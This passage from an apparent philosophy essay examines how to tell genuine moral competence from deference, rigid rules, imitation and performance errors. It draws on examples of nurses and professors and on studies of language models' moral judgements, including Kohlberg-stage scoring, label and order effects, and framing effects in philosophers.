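Block describes a man, Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones lets the first grandmaster open, plays the same move against the second, and then plays the second's reply against the first, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Jones is like the nurse who copies the whiteboard, except that the grandmasters don't know they are advising him.

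Deference produces good behaviour as long as the adviser is present, honest and right. The simplest test for deference is to remove the adviser. If one of the grandmasters leaves, Jones will soon start to play badly. But this test can be unfair to people who consult others sensibly. A good junior doctor asks her consultant about difficult cases, and we wouldn't call her incompetent for making a few more mistakes when he is away.

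A better test is to let the adviser make a mistake that the agent could notice. Suppose the consultant tells the junior doctor to see a man with a sprained wrist before a woman who is struggling to breathe. If the junior doctor questions the instruction, her usual obedience looks like a reasonable judgement about whom to trust. If she sees the man first, her good record is mostly due to the consultant.

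An agent's own moral capacity may even decline while its behaviour improves. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) discuss proposals for AI systems that would make moral decisions for people. They argue that relying on such a system to do the right thing would not improve a person's own moral abilities, and might let them weaken. Her friends would see only that she was behaving better.

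Models can also defer, for example to opinions that users report. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a sentence to some accounts of quarrels saying that most people the narrator had talked to thought she had overreacted, and the models became more likely to blame her. A small shift might be sensible, since those people may know more than she wrote down. But when the narrator insisted that she had done nothing wrong, the models often blamed her more, so they weren't simply agreeing with whoever was speaking.

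### Rigid rules

Early in the *Republic*, Socrates considers the idea that justice means telling the truth and returning what one has borrowed. He asks about a man whose friend lends him weapons, then goes mad and asks for them back. Almost everyone agrees that the man shouldn't return them. Yet someone who followed the rule "Always return what you have borrowed" would have an excellent record, because such cases are rare.

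Following a rule doesn't by itself exclude moral competence, since following a sound rule about pain is one way of responding to pain. A rigid rule is a rival explanation for good behaviour because someone who follows it responds to one morally relevant feature and ignores others. A man who returns a friend's weapons is right to care that they belong to his friend, but he should also care that his friend may kill somebody. A test can distinguish competence from rigid rule-following by keeping the fact that triggers the rule and adding another that makes it wrong to follow.

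Someone who follows the rule "return what you borrow" could pass Socrates' test by adding "unless the owner has gone mad". The tester would then need a sane owner who wants his weapon back on his way to settle a quarrel with his neighbour. This could go on for many cases. A borrower who thinks of the right exception when he first meets a new case probably understands the danger that makes it an exception, but one who has to be corrected each time has only learned more exceptions.

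Galatolo and colleagues doubt that any precept, such as "Do not lie", holds in every situation. They propose that an AI moral assistant should start from abstract values like loyalty and fairness and work out what each requires in the case at hand. This is more flexible, but it makes the agent harder to test. If someone borrows weapons from a friend who then goes mad, the precept "Return what you have borrowed" requires returning them, whereas loyalty to the friend might be a reason to return them or to hide them. A tester would have to check that the agent correctly worked out what loyalty requires, and didn't choose a verdict first and justify it as loyalty afterwards.

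### Imitating the language of morality

Someone who has heard many moral discussions can learn how they sound without learning how to judge cases. Haas and her co-authors call this the "facsimile problem", which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes as copying the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments beneath it. Fluent reasons can also accompany bad verdicts. When Albrecht and colleagues gave GPT-3 the wrong answer and asked for an explanation, it produced what they called "alarming justifications".

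A model's ability to list relevant considerations isn't much better as evidence. Zhu and Lazar compared models' marking criteria with the philosophers'. The criteria from LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2 per cent of the philosophers' content, against 89 per cent for the best model. Yet LLaMA's ordinary answers to the same dilemmas met only 54.4 per cent of the philosophers' criteria. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have a good deal of moral knowledge. That may be true, but a very small model does almost as well on this test as a leading one, so the test can't do much to show which models judge well.

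Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for imitation directly. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who considers stealing a drug that his dying wife needs and he can't afford. They asked for three answers under each of three prompts: a plain question, an instruction to reason step by step, and one to answer as a moral philosopher. Another language model then sorted more than 600 answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People reason about punishment and their own advantage at the lowest stages, about other people's expectations and the law at the middle stages, and about abstract principles such as universal rights at the highest.

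| Kohlberg stage | Models' answers | Typical human share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1% | about 15% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The models used the language of the two highest stages in 86 per cent of their answers. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, and the prompt made no statistically significant difference. For most models, the stage of the stated reasons broadly matched the chosen action. But some, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to give high-stage reasons for actions that the researchers associated with stages 3 and 4. Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch "moral decoupling". They suggest that training has taught the models to speak like mature moral reasoners without making them reason that way, which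 they call "moral ventriloquism".

The uniform language is weak evidence for that suggestion. A philosopher who believed in universal rights would also appeal to them in all six dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues write that a system giving identical outputs to different inputs isn't reasoning about the inputs, but only the stages of the answers were nearly identical. Answers about Heinz's drug and a runaway trolley can both be at stage 5 and still discuss entirely different facts. If a competent agent and an imitator would both use stage 5 or 6 language about 90 per cent of the time, finding that language has a likelihood ratio of 1.

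Differing from the human distribution isn't a sign of imitation either. Most adults don't reason at stage 5, but a machine could be competent without resembling most adults or passing through the stages in order. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the models' divergence from the human distribution, on a scale where 0 means no difference. In one place the lowest figure is about 0.20, while in another every model is above 0.60. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what companies train models to say. A high score may therefore show only that the models learned what their trainers rewarded, and the models that did the scoring had similar training.

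A mismatch between reasons and actions is more promising evidence of imitation, because an imitator has less cause to keep the two consistent. But it is difficult to assign a stage to an action, since Kohlberg studied why people thought Heinz should or shouldn't steal the drug and found that people at the same stage could defend either choice. A model that appeals to universal rights and then tells Heinz not to steal may be basing its answer on the pharmacist's rights. Even a real mismatch might come from weak practical competence rather than empty language. Mary, for example, means what she says about promises but stays in with her novel when she ought to return her friend's book.

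So the design can't distinguish imitation from a stable competence, and Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that they would need evidence about what happens inside the models to establish their interpretation. They also suggest a better behavioural test, with pairs of dilemmas in which the impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the right action. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging each step of a model's argument, on the assumption that an imitation will fail when someone questions the inference. Suppose a model says that a doctor must tell a patient his diagnosis because the patient has a right to decide about his own life. The tester then adds that the patient has asked not to know. A model that had only learned to associate patients' rights with telling the truth would probably repeat its advice, while one that had followed its own argument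 would conclude that the same right is now a reason for the doctor to say nothing.

### A cue that never comes apart

Each of these tests needs a case in which competence and the rival explanation lead to different behaviour. Suppose there are no such cases. Everyone in pain has a faint flush behind the ears, which deepens as the pain gets worse, and nobody else ever has it. A nurse who feels nothing in particular about pain always goes to the patient with the deepest flush. She always chooses the right patient, and no record of her choices could distinguish her from a nurse who responds to pain.

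One view is that the nurse does respond to pain. Every nurse relies on some outward sign of pain, and the flush is a much better one than groaning. If a patient's pain eases, the flush fades and she goes to someone else, so her choice depends on his pain in just the way sensitivity seems to require. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, took a similar view of language. He thought that if a robot behaved in just the ways essential to speaking a language, people could credit it with the same implicit knowledge as a human speaker, however different its mechanism.

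Others think the mechanism matters. Arpaly would say that the nurse's reason for choosing a patient isn't what makes the choice right, just as fair prices remain accidental when an invisible hand guarantees them. Block argues that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation although only one of them was intelligent. But he would still call Martians intelligent if they turned out to think by very different processes from ours. He calls the machine in his example unintelligent because its replies merely echo the intelligence of its programmers. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects this argument on the grounds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

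Block's machine is an awkward case for the sensitivity account, because during its hour of conversation its moral advice would change whenever someone typed a fact that mattered. The machine would go on giving good advice after the people who wrote its replies had all died, which makes it harder to attribute the sensitivity to them, as one could with the whiteboard. It seems better to accept that the machine is competent at judging cases for an hour, but to deny that it understands them or deserves any credit.

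The nurse is easier to classify, because she can believe that a patient has the flush without the pain, even if the two always occur together. Suppose a colleague tells her, falsely, that a new drug has given the man in bed four a flush but no pain. If she looks for other signs of pain, she was using the flush as evidence of pain. If she goes straight to bed four anyway, she was following the flush. A tester can do much the same with a language model by describing a patient who is flushed but comfortable, whether or not such a patient has ever existed.

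If nobody could coherently describe a case with one feature and not the other, it would be doubtful that there were two features at all. A nurse who went to whoever was hurting most would be responding to pain itself rather than a cue for it, because hurting is being in pain. The flush, by contrast, accompanies pain only because of how people's bodies happen to work, and sensitivity to pain depends on what an agent would do if that changed. The nurse who goes straight to bed four therefore lacks that sensitivity, although her patients would be no worse off until somebody invented the drug.

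## Why systematic failure counts against competence

The nurse who goes straight to the flushed but comfortable man makes a mistake she would repeat with anyone else who was flushed but not in pain. An observer can learn more from this mistake than from most wrong decisions because it is part of a pattern.

### Slips, patterns and gaps

A slip is an isolated failure. A nurse might misread a bed number one afternoon and help the wrong man first, which nobody could have predicted from the patient, the hour or the ward. A systematic failure recurs whenever some identifiable feature is present, as it would if she were slow with every patient who spoke little English. A gap is a failure confined to one domain. She might judge pain perfectly but chat about her patients' diagnoses in the lift because nobody taught her to keep them secret. That gap counts against her competence in confidentiality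 but hardly at all against her competence in judging pain, whereas a failure that depends on a patient's language could affect every kind of decision she makes.

Error rates help to distinguish slips from a pattern. Suppose the nurse got 10 of 100 decisions wrong, and 9 of those 10 were among the 20 decisions involving patients who spoke little English. Her error rate is 45 per cent for those decisions and about 1 per cent for the rest. If the mistakes had fallen at random, the chance of at least nine being among those 20 decisions would be less than one in a million. But a manager who tried enough features would probably find one that seemed to fit almost any ten mistakes, so the manager should check the pattern on new decisions.

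The feature that the failures follow can be difficult to find. A language model that often answers "no" to moral questions might favor whichever option comes second, the label "B", the word "no" or condemning people. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) treats position, label, answer word and verdict as separate influences. A model that favors the word "no" isn't necessarily strict, because "no" condemns an action if the question is whether it was acceptable and excuses it if the question is whether it was wrong.

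### The argument from failure

The argument from systematic failure to missing competence has three premises:

1. An agent with the competence would usually succeed across its whole range.
2. The agent often fails within that range, and its failures recur with a morally irrelevant feature.
3. No interfering condition explains the failures.
4. So the agent lacks the competence, or has a narrower one than people supposed.

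Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a more demanding version. On that version, an agent with a capacity should do well on every type of task that the capacity is enough for, so failure on even one type lowers our confidence that the agent has it. They accept the inference only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the agent having the capacity. The words "usually" and "often" in the version above allow for slips, and the third premise deals with rival explanations.

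The second premise mentions a morally irrelevant feature because competence is sensitivity to the relevant ones. If the nurse's choices change with a patient's accent while the pain stays the same, something other than pain is affecting those choices. Failing to distinguish between cases that differ in morally relevant ways also counts against competence. A model that refuses every request fails in this way, and we can see that without finding an irrelevant feature that influences it.

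The third premise is the hardest to establish, because people often make systematic errors even when they have the knowledge they seem to lack. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although most of them know that Noah built it. Grzankowski and colleagues use this example and point out that psychologists don't take such errors to show that people can't reason about the subject at all. Chomsky had also allowed that performance errors could be characteristic as well as random. An observer can use a pattern of errors to decide where to look for a cause, which may or may not be a lack of competence.

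The conclusion also allows for a narrower competence. If the nurse does well with English speakers and badly with everyone else, it would be odd to say that she can't respond to pain. Her competence is limited to English speakers, unless she also does well with other patients when she has an interpreter.

### Decent people who handle moral problems badly

People can lack moral competence without having bad values. *Moral Incompetence* (Morton, 2006) describes people who are kind, fair and well-intentioned but tend to make the wrong choices in certain kinds of moral problem.

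One of Morton's examples is Ruth, a professor who has chaired a student's oral exam. She tells the student, Sam, that he has passed, and then that most of the examiners don't think he has what it takes to do research. When he looks distressed, she praises his intelligence, offers strong references for law school and leaves to teach a class. Sam, who had no idea of the examiners' doubts, falls into a dangerous depression. Anyone can misjudge one such conversation, but Morton supposes that Ruth does so repeatedly, particularly when she has to balance someone's interests against a duty to the institution. The kindness she intends never comes across, and she is too confident of her good intentions to notice the results.

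George promises a friend that he will recommend him as the best candidate for a job. Then, in a burst of enthusiasm for a younger colleague's work, he promises her the same. He soon sees the problem, but Morton thinks he failed by not foreseeing it. Teresa withdraws her application for a promotion out of sympathy for a colleague who also wants it, though she may have children to support and no other chance. Morton counts this as a moral mistake because Teresa ought to consider her own interests as well as other people's.

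Morton compares moral competence with riding a unicycle, and doesn't conclude that there is a separate moral faculty that these people lack. A rider has to combine several abilities in a way that works. Some people who can't ride have poor balance, but others can walk a tightrope, and a few people with only average balance and coordination suddenly learn to ride after half an hour of falling off. Handling a moral problem similarly requires someone to manage a lot of information, imagine other people's situations, predict consequences and understand her own motives. She can be fairly good at each without being able to combine them when it matters.

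If Morton is right, testing each ability separately could miss the failure. Ruth would do well on a test of whether she knows that honesty and kindness both matter, and perhaps on a test of reading faces. But she fails to respond to Sam's distress while she is delivering the committee's verdict.

Interference excuses a failure only if the competence in question isn't supposed to cope with that interference. A defender of Ruth could say that responsibility makes her nervous, and that nerves interfere with her tact. Morton's description partly supports this, since he says that her awareness of responsibility blunts her social delicacy. But professors usually carry some responsibility when they give students bad news, so Ruth's job requires her to be tactful under it. She may well have a narrower competence in tactful conversation among friends.

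### Five failures in ten

Numbers help to show how much the third premise matters. On the mornings when the whiteboard lists patients alphabetically, a competent nurse chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time, and one who copies the whiteboard 50 per cent. Suppose a nurse makes ten decisions on such mornings and gets five wrong:

- probability of those results if she is competent: 0.95⁵ × 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00000024
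- probability if she is copying: 0.50¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098
- likelihood ratio: about 4,000 to 1 in favour of copying

An observer who had been 90 per cent sure that the nurse was competent should now put the probability at about 0.2 per cent. The five right decisions do little to offset her mistakes, because each mistake outweighs several of them.

Now suppose the nurse had worked a double shift before each of those mornings, and that even a competent nurse that tired just follows the list. A third hypothesis, that she is competent but too tired to show it, then predicts a success rate of 50 per cent, just as missing competence does. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore 1, so her failures, however many there are, are no evidence for one over the other.

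To separate the two, her manager can let her sleep and then give her ten new decisions with an alphabetical list. If tiredness was the problem, she should now get about 95 per cent right. The table follows an observer who begins by thinking that she is probably competent and not badly affected by tiredness:

| Hypothesis | At first | After five failures in ten | After nine right out of ten when rested | After five right out of ten when rested |
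|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, even when tired | 80% | 0.1% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Competent, but not when tired | 10% | 50% | 97% | under 0.1% |
| Not competent | 10% | 50% | 3% | over 99.9% |

The last two columns are alternatives, and each starts from the 50 per cent in the column before them. After the first ten decisions, the observer is almost certain that something is wrong but cannot tell whether the nurse lacks the competence. Either result of the retest settles that question.

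Testing the nurse when she is rested settles only whether tiredness explains her failure. If she fails again, a friend might blame the lighting, and after a third failure, say that she was upset. Any of these explanations could be true, and her manager can test each one because it predicts that she would succeed under some condition. The claim that something always gets in the way when anyone checks makes no such prediction. It is like the rigged hypotheses that Mayo rejects, because it could explain away any evidence against any agent's competence.

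A retest should also remove the interference without doing the nurse's work for her. After a night's sleep, she still has to find out for herself who is in pain. If her manager instead wrote each patient's pain score beside his name, she might choose correctly every time without having become more attentive.

The figure of 4,000 also depends on how well a competent nurse would do on the same test. If an alphabetical list confuses everyone, and competent nurses choose correctly only 70 per cent of the time, the same five failures favour copying by only about 2.4 to 1. To draw a conclusion from an agent's failures, we need to know how competent agents do under the same conditions.

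### Equal conditions for people and machines

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers comparing people with machines have often neglected this requirement. Developmental psychologists learned to take it seriously by studying infants. Babies who drop their toys as if unaware that unsupported objects fall may just have poor control of their hands. When experimenters show them objects that either rest on a surface or float in mid-air, infants look longer at the floating ones, as if surprised, so they know more about gravity than their handling of toys suggests.

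An agent may still fail when the test is fairer. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, possibly because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. To remove that obstacle, researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack competence for language, since the failure remained after the most obvious interference was gone.

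To compare people with machines, Firestone recommends giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each so that both can show what they know. For example, people sorting pictures can usually describe what they see in their own words, while a program may have to choose from a fixed list of labels. A fair experimenter would give people the same list before counting the program's odd choices against it.

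Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the point to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They observe that researchers readily warn against inferring competence from a model's successes but seldom against inferring incompetence from its failures, although psychologists give both warnings about people. They describe several kinds of interference. A task may require an extra skill. For example, a model asked which of two sentences is better English may do worse than the probabilities it assigns to them would suggest. A model may also have to answer without intermediate steps, like a student doing a long sum in her head. Or one process inside the model may disrupt another, as when memorised answers override a general method the model has also learned.

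The way a model takes in text can interfere with its performance, as it does in spelling. In 2024, language models had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a model receives the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as ten letters. They compare the failure to a limit of perception. Someone who had only ever seen the Chinese characters for "strawberry" could know everything about the fruit, and be good at counting, without knowing how many r's the English word has. The models' errors were systematic, but they were poor evidence that the models couldn't count. To test whether the chunks caused the errors, one could type the letters with spaces between them and ask again.

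This excuse doesn't apply to most moral failures. A model that reads about a man clenching his jaw receives the words it needs, however the text is split up. A tester who blames the format for a moral mistake needs to explain how the format hides something relevant or interferes with the answer.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against denying a model's competence because it works differently from a person. A program that adds by a method no human uses can still add, as long as the method works on new sums. This warning is about how an agent reaches the right answer and under what conditions. It doesn't justify lowering the standard for what is right, so if the patient in more pain should go first when a nurse is choosing, the same patient should go first when a program is choosing.

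Judging models by their failures also risks a double standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation", which means judging other creatures or machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Someone who demands nearly perfect scores from a model but excuses people's errors as lapses makes this mistake. Experimenters should either excuse similar lapses in both, or count them in both and test both under matching conditions.

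Failures also affect other people, so fairness to the agent isn't the only consideration. A patient who waits an hour in pain is no better off because the nurse was competent but tired. Someone deciding whether to use a system on a ward needs to know how it performs there, with interruptions and hurried questions. The excuse matters more for deciding what to do next, since rest may help a tired nurse and a different format may help a model, while missing competence needs training.

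### Signs of a performance error

Three signs suggest that a failure is a performance error: it disappears when the interference does, the agent recognises it, and it also affects unrelated tasks. Each sign can mislead on its own.

Retesting the nurse after rest is a way to check for the first sign. Some failures have not yet been retested this way. Wasson and colleagues gave five language models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as physical harm and disloyalty, and asked which was morally worse. They used six sets of 21 pairs, covering seven moral principles in decreasing order of severity, and showed every pair in both orders. In 26 of the 30 combinations of a model and a set, reversing the order changed the model's ranking of the principles or which of its choices failed to form a consistent ranking. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the most serious wrong to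 the second least serious.

That is a clear failure of invariance, but the researchers made the models answer with a single number and with reasoning switched off so that they could read the probability of each answer directly. They acknowledge they don't know whether deliberation would make the choices more orderly. The figure of 26 out of 30 may also overstate the failure, because a ranking of seven items can change when the model reverses its choice in a few close pairs, even if most of its choices stay the same.

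A failure can also disappear because an agent has learned to suppress one symptom. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model trained on moral argument changed its verdict less often than before when researchers reversed the order of the options. In highly ambiguous cases, the rate fell from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent. But the model accepted a user's slanted framing of a problem slightly more often (7.5 per cent, up from 5.2), and it was about as likely as before to side with whoever was telling the story, even when it was given both sides' versions separately. A tester who checked only the order of the options might have concluded that an interfering condition had gone and a sound competence had emerged.

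The second sign is recognizing the error afterwards. People who miss the mistake in the question about Moses and the Ark see it as soon as someone says "Noah". A tired nurse who looks at yesterday's record may also say at once that she should have gone to the other man first, while someone who follows the list sees nothing to regret. Ruth doesn't notice the harm she does, so her failure looks more like incompetence.

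Admitting a mistake afterwards is weak evidence of competence, because a person or a model may admit to anything under pressure. The observer should mix right and wrong decisions and ask the agent to find the mistakes. If it rejects 90 per cent of the wrong decisions and 10 per cent of the right ones, its rejection of a decision has a likelihood ratio of 9 as evidence of a mistake. If it rejects 90 per cent of both, the ratio is 1, and its admissions are no evidence that it can recognise mistakes. Even an ability to recognise mistakes may show competence at judging but not at acting, as with Mary and the book she failed to return.

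The third sign is trouble with unrelated tasks. A nurse who is too tired to notice pain will probably also miscount tablets. A model that always prefers the second option will do so in questions about geography as well as killing. If the trouble appears only in moral cases, a general interference can't explain it. But trouble everywhere doesn't prove that the person or model has moral competence, because someone with severe dementia may fail at both moral problems and sums after losing both abilities. Broad failure shows that the cause isn't specifically moral, but the retest is still needed to show whether any moral competence remains once the cause is gone.

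### How much failure is too much

Even experts fail systematically. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which people read hypothetical cases affected professional philosophers' moral judgements about as much as other people's. They then looked for conditions that would protect philosophers from this effect, recruiting 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects for *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*.

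Each participant rated two versions of the trolley problem on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting the vehicle onto a side track averaged 3.2 when that case came first, but 4.2 when it followed a case of pushing or dropping someone into the vehicle's path. When diverting came first, 24 per cent of participants rated diverting and pushing as morally equal, compared with 45 per cent when pushing came first. The order affected the philosophers no less than the other participants.

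Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people at risk from a disaster and one that might save all or none. Among the philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the description gave the number who would die, and 32 per cent did when it gave the equivalent number who would be saved. Among the other academics, the share fell from 83 to 43 per cent. Neither a compulsory pause for reflection nor familiarity with the problems reduced the effects. Later studies have confirmed that the order of presentation affects philosophers' judgments, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

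Few people would infer from this that philosophers lack moral competence, even though the failures are systematic, follow an irrelevant feature and survive an attempt to remove the likely interference. One reason not to infer it is that most judgements stay the same. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, estimated how many by comparing the answers of groups who saw different versions of a case. In one study, participants read about a man who lied about a car he was selling. Of those who read about him deceiving a stranger first, 88 per cent thought it worse to deceive a friend, compared with 66 per cent of those who read about the friend first. The 22-point difference suggests that 78 per cent of participants would have made the same judgement in either order. Across all the significant effects that Demaree-Cotton collected, an average of 80 per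 cent of judgements would have stayed the same, ranging from 60 to 96 per cent.

Demaree-Cotton was replying to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. He had given 45 per cent as an example of too high a chance of error. Demaree-Cotton tentatively suggests that 80 per cent stability is enough for initial, revisable trust, and notes that most of the cases were strange dilemmas, about which people probably have weaker opinions than about everyday wrongs.

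The true share of stable judgements could be well below the estimated 80 per cent, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a change of wording would lead 30 people in 100 to switch from "wrong" to "right" and 10 to switch from "right" to "wrong". If two groups each saw one wording, their answers would differ by only 20 percentage points, although the verdicts of 40 people in 100 depended on the wording. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong object that studies of separate groups can't measure the effect accurately, so they gave the different versions to the same people.

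Other critics doubt that counting reversed verdicts is enough. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that framing can matter by making people more or less convinced, even if they don't change their minds. Joshua May has defended moral beliefs by arguing that framing changes only a minority of judgements, and those only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute his estimates and argue that framing would be a problem even if they were correct.

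Stable judgements can still be wrong. Also, an average stability of 80 per cent could mean that everyone's judgement changes with the wording in a fifth of such cases, or that a fifth of people always change their judgement with the wording and the rest never do. Demaree-Cotton points out that existing studies don't distinguish these possibilities, so we can't use them to judge how competent any one philosopher is.

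In Oh and Demberg's relabelling experiment, language models faced dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one group of people or animals to spare another. The researchers counted how often a choice changed when letters replaced the "Case" labels. To find out whether a model simply couldn't cope with the format, they also gave it clear cases, in which the car could either kill some pedestrians or swerve and spare them without hurting anyone. The percentages for clear cases are averages over eight ways of wording the question:

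| Model | Dilemma choices changed by new labels | Clear cases right with "Case" labels | Clear cases right with letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B | 53% | 90% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 88% | 81% |
| LLaMa3-8B | 36% | 94% | 91% |
| LLaMa3.1-70B | 20% | 99% | 94% |

All four models are old now, but the design shows how to separate the explanations. LLaMa2-7B got most of the clear cases right with the first set of labels but did no better than chance with letters, because it tended to choose "(B)" regardless of what "(B)" stood for. The letters interfered with an ability it had shown with the first set. LLaMa3.1-70B handled both formats in clear cases, so Oh and Demberg concluded that its unstable choices in the dilemmas came from a failure of moral reasoning.

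That conclusion seems too strong. Where two options are about equally bad, a label can decide the choice without overriding any good reason. Oh and Demberg also tried pairs of groups that differed in only one respect, and checked whether a model chose the same group under three prompts, averaging over seven ways of varying them. If a model chose at random, its three answers would disagree 75 per cent of the time. LLaMa3.1-70B's answers disagreed in 70 per cent of the pairs that differed only in gender, but in 22 per cent of those that differed in the number of victims and 16 per cent of those that set people against pets. A competent agent has no reason to prefer killing men to killing women, so near-random choices there aren't a moral failure. It does have a reason to spare people before pets, and a label shouldn't decide that choice even 16 per cent of the time. The model seems to have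 been somewhat sensitive to what mattered, but less than it should have been.

The model changed 20 per cent of its choices in the ordinary dilemmas when the labels changed, which matches Demaree-Cotton's average for people. The figures aren't equivalent, because the human one is a minimum and comes from different cases. Changing the labels is also more trivial than changing the order of the cases, since reading about a push before a diversion could remind someone of a relevant comparison. Across all 16 versions of Oh and Demberg's prompt, only 12.6 per cent of LLaMa3.1-70B's choices stayed the same. Demaree-Cotton knew of no study of how several such influences combine in people, so we don't know whether philosophers would do better. But anyone who thinks that 20 per cent proves a model incompetent has to explain why it doesn't prove the same of philosophers.

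A percentage alone can't set the limit, because what the irrelevant feature can override matters more. A tester could start with a close dilemma and gradually strengthen the reasons on one side, for example by adding victims, until the labels or the order stopped changing the verdict. An agent whose verdict wavers only when sensible people find the choice close has a somewhat noisy competence. But if the label still decides whether a car hits a crowd or an empty barrier, the agent isn't responding to the crowd under those conditions, however good its average is.

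### A mistake or a different rule

Calling a wrong answer a failure to apply a rule assumes that the agent was trying to follow that rule. Saul Kripke questions this kind of assumption in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who now works out 68 + 57, which should be 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every earlier sum fits both rules, so an answer of 5 could be a mistake in addition or a correct use of "quus".

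Kripke argues that being disposed to add can't be what makes a person mean addition, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. If their dispositions fixed the rule, those mistakes would be correct applications of some stranger rule. Saying that the person would give the true sum if nothing interfered doesn't help unless one can say what counts as interference without already assuming that the person means addition. Kripke saw that this was also a problem for the linguists' notion of competence.

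The same question applies to the nurse. If she neglects patients who speak little English, she may be trying to treat the patient in most pain first but making mistakes, or she may be following, without mistakes, a rule to treat the English speaker in most pain first. Arpaly's Ron, who thinks killing is wrong only when the victim is Jewish, does follow a restricted rule of this kind.

On the sensitivity account, an observer does not need to answer all of this question. The nurse's choice is wrong because someone in worse pain had to wait, whichever rule she had in mind. In arithmetic, by contrast, the sceptic's question is which function the person means, so no outside standard can answer it. The observer still needs to know whether the nurse has a wider sensitivity that something is blocking or only a narrow one, and an interpreter can help to find out. If the language barrier kept her from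 learning how much pain people were in, she will now go to them promptly. If she follows the restricted rule, she will still leave them until last, even though she understands them.

A determined sceptic could propose that her rule covers English speakers and anyone with an interpreter. Like other rigged hypotheses, this one should start with a very low probability. This practical reply does not refute Kripke's sceptic, who denies that there is any fact about which rule a person means and would not be satisfied by more evidence.

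The worry about interference is more pressing, because the argument from failure depends on its third premise. If an observer called something an interfering condition just because the nurse chose wrongly when it was present, no failure could count against her. The observer can avoid this circle by identifying interference through tasks with undisputed answers. Lack of sleep makes nurses miscount tablets and misread charts, so the observer can call it an interfering condition without first deciding which moral rule the nurse follows. Kripke's sceptic could also ask which rule she follows in counting, but that doubt would apply to every test. A patient's accent doesn't make her miscount tablets, so it doesn't excuse her if she still leaves him until last when an interpreter is standing beside the bed.

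## Failures that disappeared under a better test

When a nurse fails a test at the end of a double shift, her manager can retest her after a night's sleep. Researchers who suspect that something interfered with performance usually have to redesign the task instead, and the new task may be easier or measure something else. Researchers have redesigned some tests that psychopathic offenders had failed and others that language models had failed. The failures shrank or disappeared each time, though not always because the new test had removed an interfering condition.

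### Offenders who condemned everything

Children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but they won't say the same about hitting someone or pulling their hair. Psychologists call talking in class a conventional wrong and hitting a moral wrong. They describe hitting as authority-independent because a teacher's permission wouldn't make it acceptable.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair used this distinction to test people with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by a lack of empathy and often by antisocial behaviour. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, his participants were psychiatric patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder, and they struggled to tell moral wrongs from conventional ones. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, adds that the sample was small and that the mistakes went in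 one direction. The patients tended to say that none of the wrongs would be acceptable, whoever allowed them.

Blair blamed psychopaths' lack of empathy. Someone who doesn't feel for victims may see no special reason not to hurt people, so hitting a stranger and parking on a double yellow line are both just against the rules. Levy finds the result puzzling if this explanation is right. If the participants thought of every rule as a mere convention, they should have said that a teacher could permit hitting. Instead, they said that nobody could permit talking. Blair answered that his participants were locked up and wanted to seem reformed, so they made a show of respecting every rule. Levy mentions another reading, that psychopaths regard all rules as moral.

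If Blair was right that the patients were putting on a show, their wish to impress was an interfering condition that might have hidden a competence, though it isn't obvious that it did. Hardly anyone thinks it wrong to talk in class with the teacher's permission, so a patient who knew the difference between moral and conventional rules would have seemed more normal if he had called it acceptable.

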